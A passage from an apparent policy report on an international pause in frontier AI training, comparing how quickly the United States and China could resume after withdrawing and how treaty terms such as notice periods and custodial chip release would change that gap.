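Gan's model concerns a secret advance. After an open withdrawal, the other country knows at once that it must respond, so its delay is the time between the two restarts. If it restarts three months after its rival, the delay uses up a quarter of the 12-month catch-up time at the start of Gan's pause, and more than half of the remaining 5.74 months by month 24. Between countries with equal computing power, after one year the catch-up time is only 2.37 months, so the rival would already have drawn ahead.

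A country that overtakes a paused rival can still lose the race. In Gan's main example, a follower that advances from the start of the pause overtakes the leader's frozen level, but the leader is still the first to reach AI better than any human expert. Once in front, the follower no longer benefits from diffusion, and its own research is much slower. A short lead is therefore most valuable if the new model gives its owner an immediate advantage, such as much faster AI research or a cyberattack the rival cannot stop. It is much less valuable if the rival can steal the model or has a better one within weeks.

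Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the treaty preserved that lead, China could restart training three months sooner and still have the weaker model for a while.

A government may also choose not to restart as quickly as it could. When Gan applies the scenario's estimate that a race would carry an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, the leader prefers to keep waiting during the first 6.1 months of the pause, even if its rival advances. A plan to restart quickly would therefore not deter anyone during those months.

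### The case for each side

The strongest reason to expect the United States to resume first is the number of chips it already has installed in large clusters. Its companies can start in working data centers, and they get more new chips each year than Chinese companies do. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that American data-center projects move faster than those in most other countries, although grid limits, permitting and political opposition are growing obstacles. The American case is weaker if the treaty puts the chips in storage, because their owners would then have to find new power and may not trust a second investment boom.

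The case for China resuming first rests on concentrating its chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that progress depends on the computing power in a single project, and that American chips are divided among many companies. In the group's scenario, China gathers two thirds of its chips into one national effort. Two thirds of its current stock would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, comparable to Colossus 2, though Google has nearly four times as many. Concentrated chips, quick state orders and spare electricity could put China ahead if American chips stayed divided among rival companies or locked in storage. The case is weaker if one large American site is enough for the training run.

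A planner could reasonably distrust both forecasts. Cottier and Bye's 90 percent interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilization, the example run would take 804 days at the low end and 205 at the high end, so the uncertainty about this one site is larger than any gap between the countries in the table. One plausible adjustment also reverses the countries' order in the estimates for stored chips and for the ten-year cap. The American lead with chips still running is more reliable because it depends on clusters that already exist, but a treaty could change those clusters before any country withdrew.

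### Treaty terms that would narrow the gap

A longer notice period would help most when the countries differ in how fast they can rebuild. If both may rebuild during the notice period but not train, the formula is:

finish = the later of (decision + rebuilding) and (notice period) + run

If the chips were in storage and the treaty required no notice, China would resume frontier training four months before the United States. A four-month notice period would not change that lead, because neither country could be ready by then. Twelve months' notice would cut the lead to a month and a half, because China would be ready but would have to wait, and fourteen months' notice would remove it.

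If the chips were already running, a notice period for withdrawal would help China catch up. China might need nine months to move 500,000 of its chips to one site, as in the stored-chips case, so after twelve months' notice both countries could start a two-month training run on the same day. This requires the departing country to wait until the notice period ends before it starts training.

Storing chips away from power would lengthen both countries' breakout times, but by itself it could turn an American lead into a Chinese one. A release schedule would be fairer. If outside custodians returned 50,000 H100-equivalents a month to each country, both would need ten months to collect the example cluster. Most of the remaining difference would come from preparing the halls, which each government could do while it waited. The custodians would need to keep the chips where neither country could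 easily seize them.

A treaty could limit preparation by banning reserve substations, fast training networks in inference centers, and practice runs above a small size. Inspectors could check the equipment fairly easily but would struggle to detect plans and contracts. If China can hide preparations better than the United States, a strict ban might widen the gap it was meant to close. Requiring both countries to declare their preparations would be easier to enforce.

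Matched readiness would instead allow each country one inspected site of the same size, with power connected and a trained crew. If each site had 500,000 H100-equivalents and took one month to prepare, the United States would finish in 4.5 months and China in 3.5. The gap would be small, but both countries could break out quickly.

Negotiators would therefore have to choose between equal restart times and long ones. Gan's results suggest that equality also has a drawback, because rivals with similar computing power have less time to respond and need more monitoring. A long notice period combined with a slow, equal release of chips partly avoids this problem, since neither country can resume at full scale for months. Gan's proposal for matched safety research could also help. If both countries had to do the same safety work during the pause, each would gain more from cooperating, and the agreement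 in the main example could last until month 25.5 instead of 18.9.
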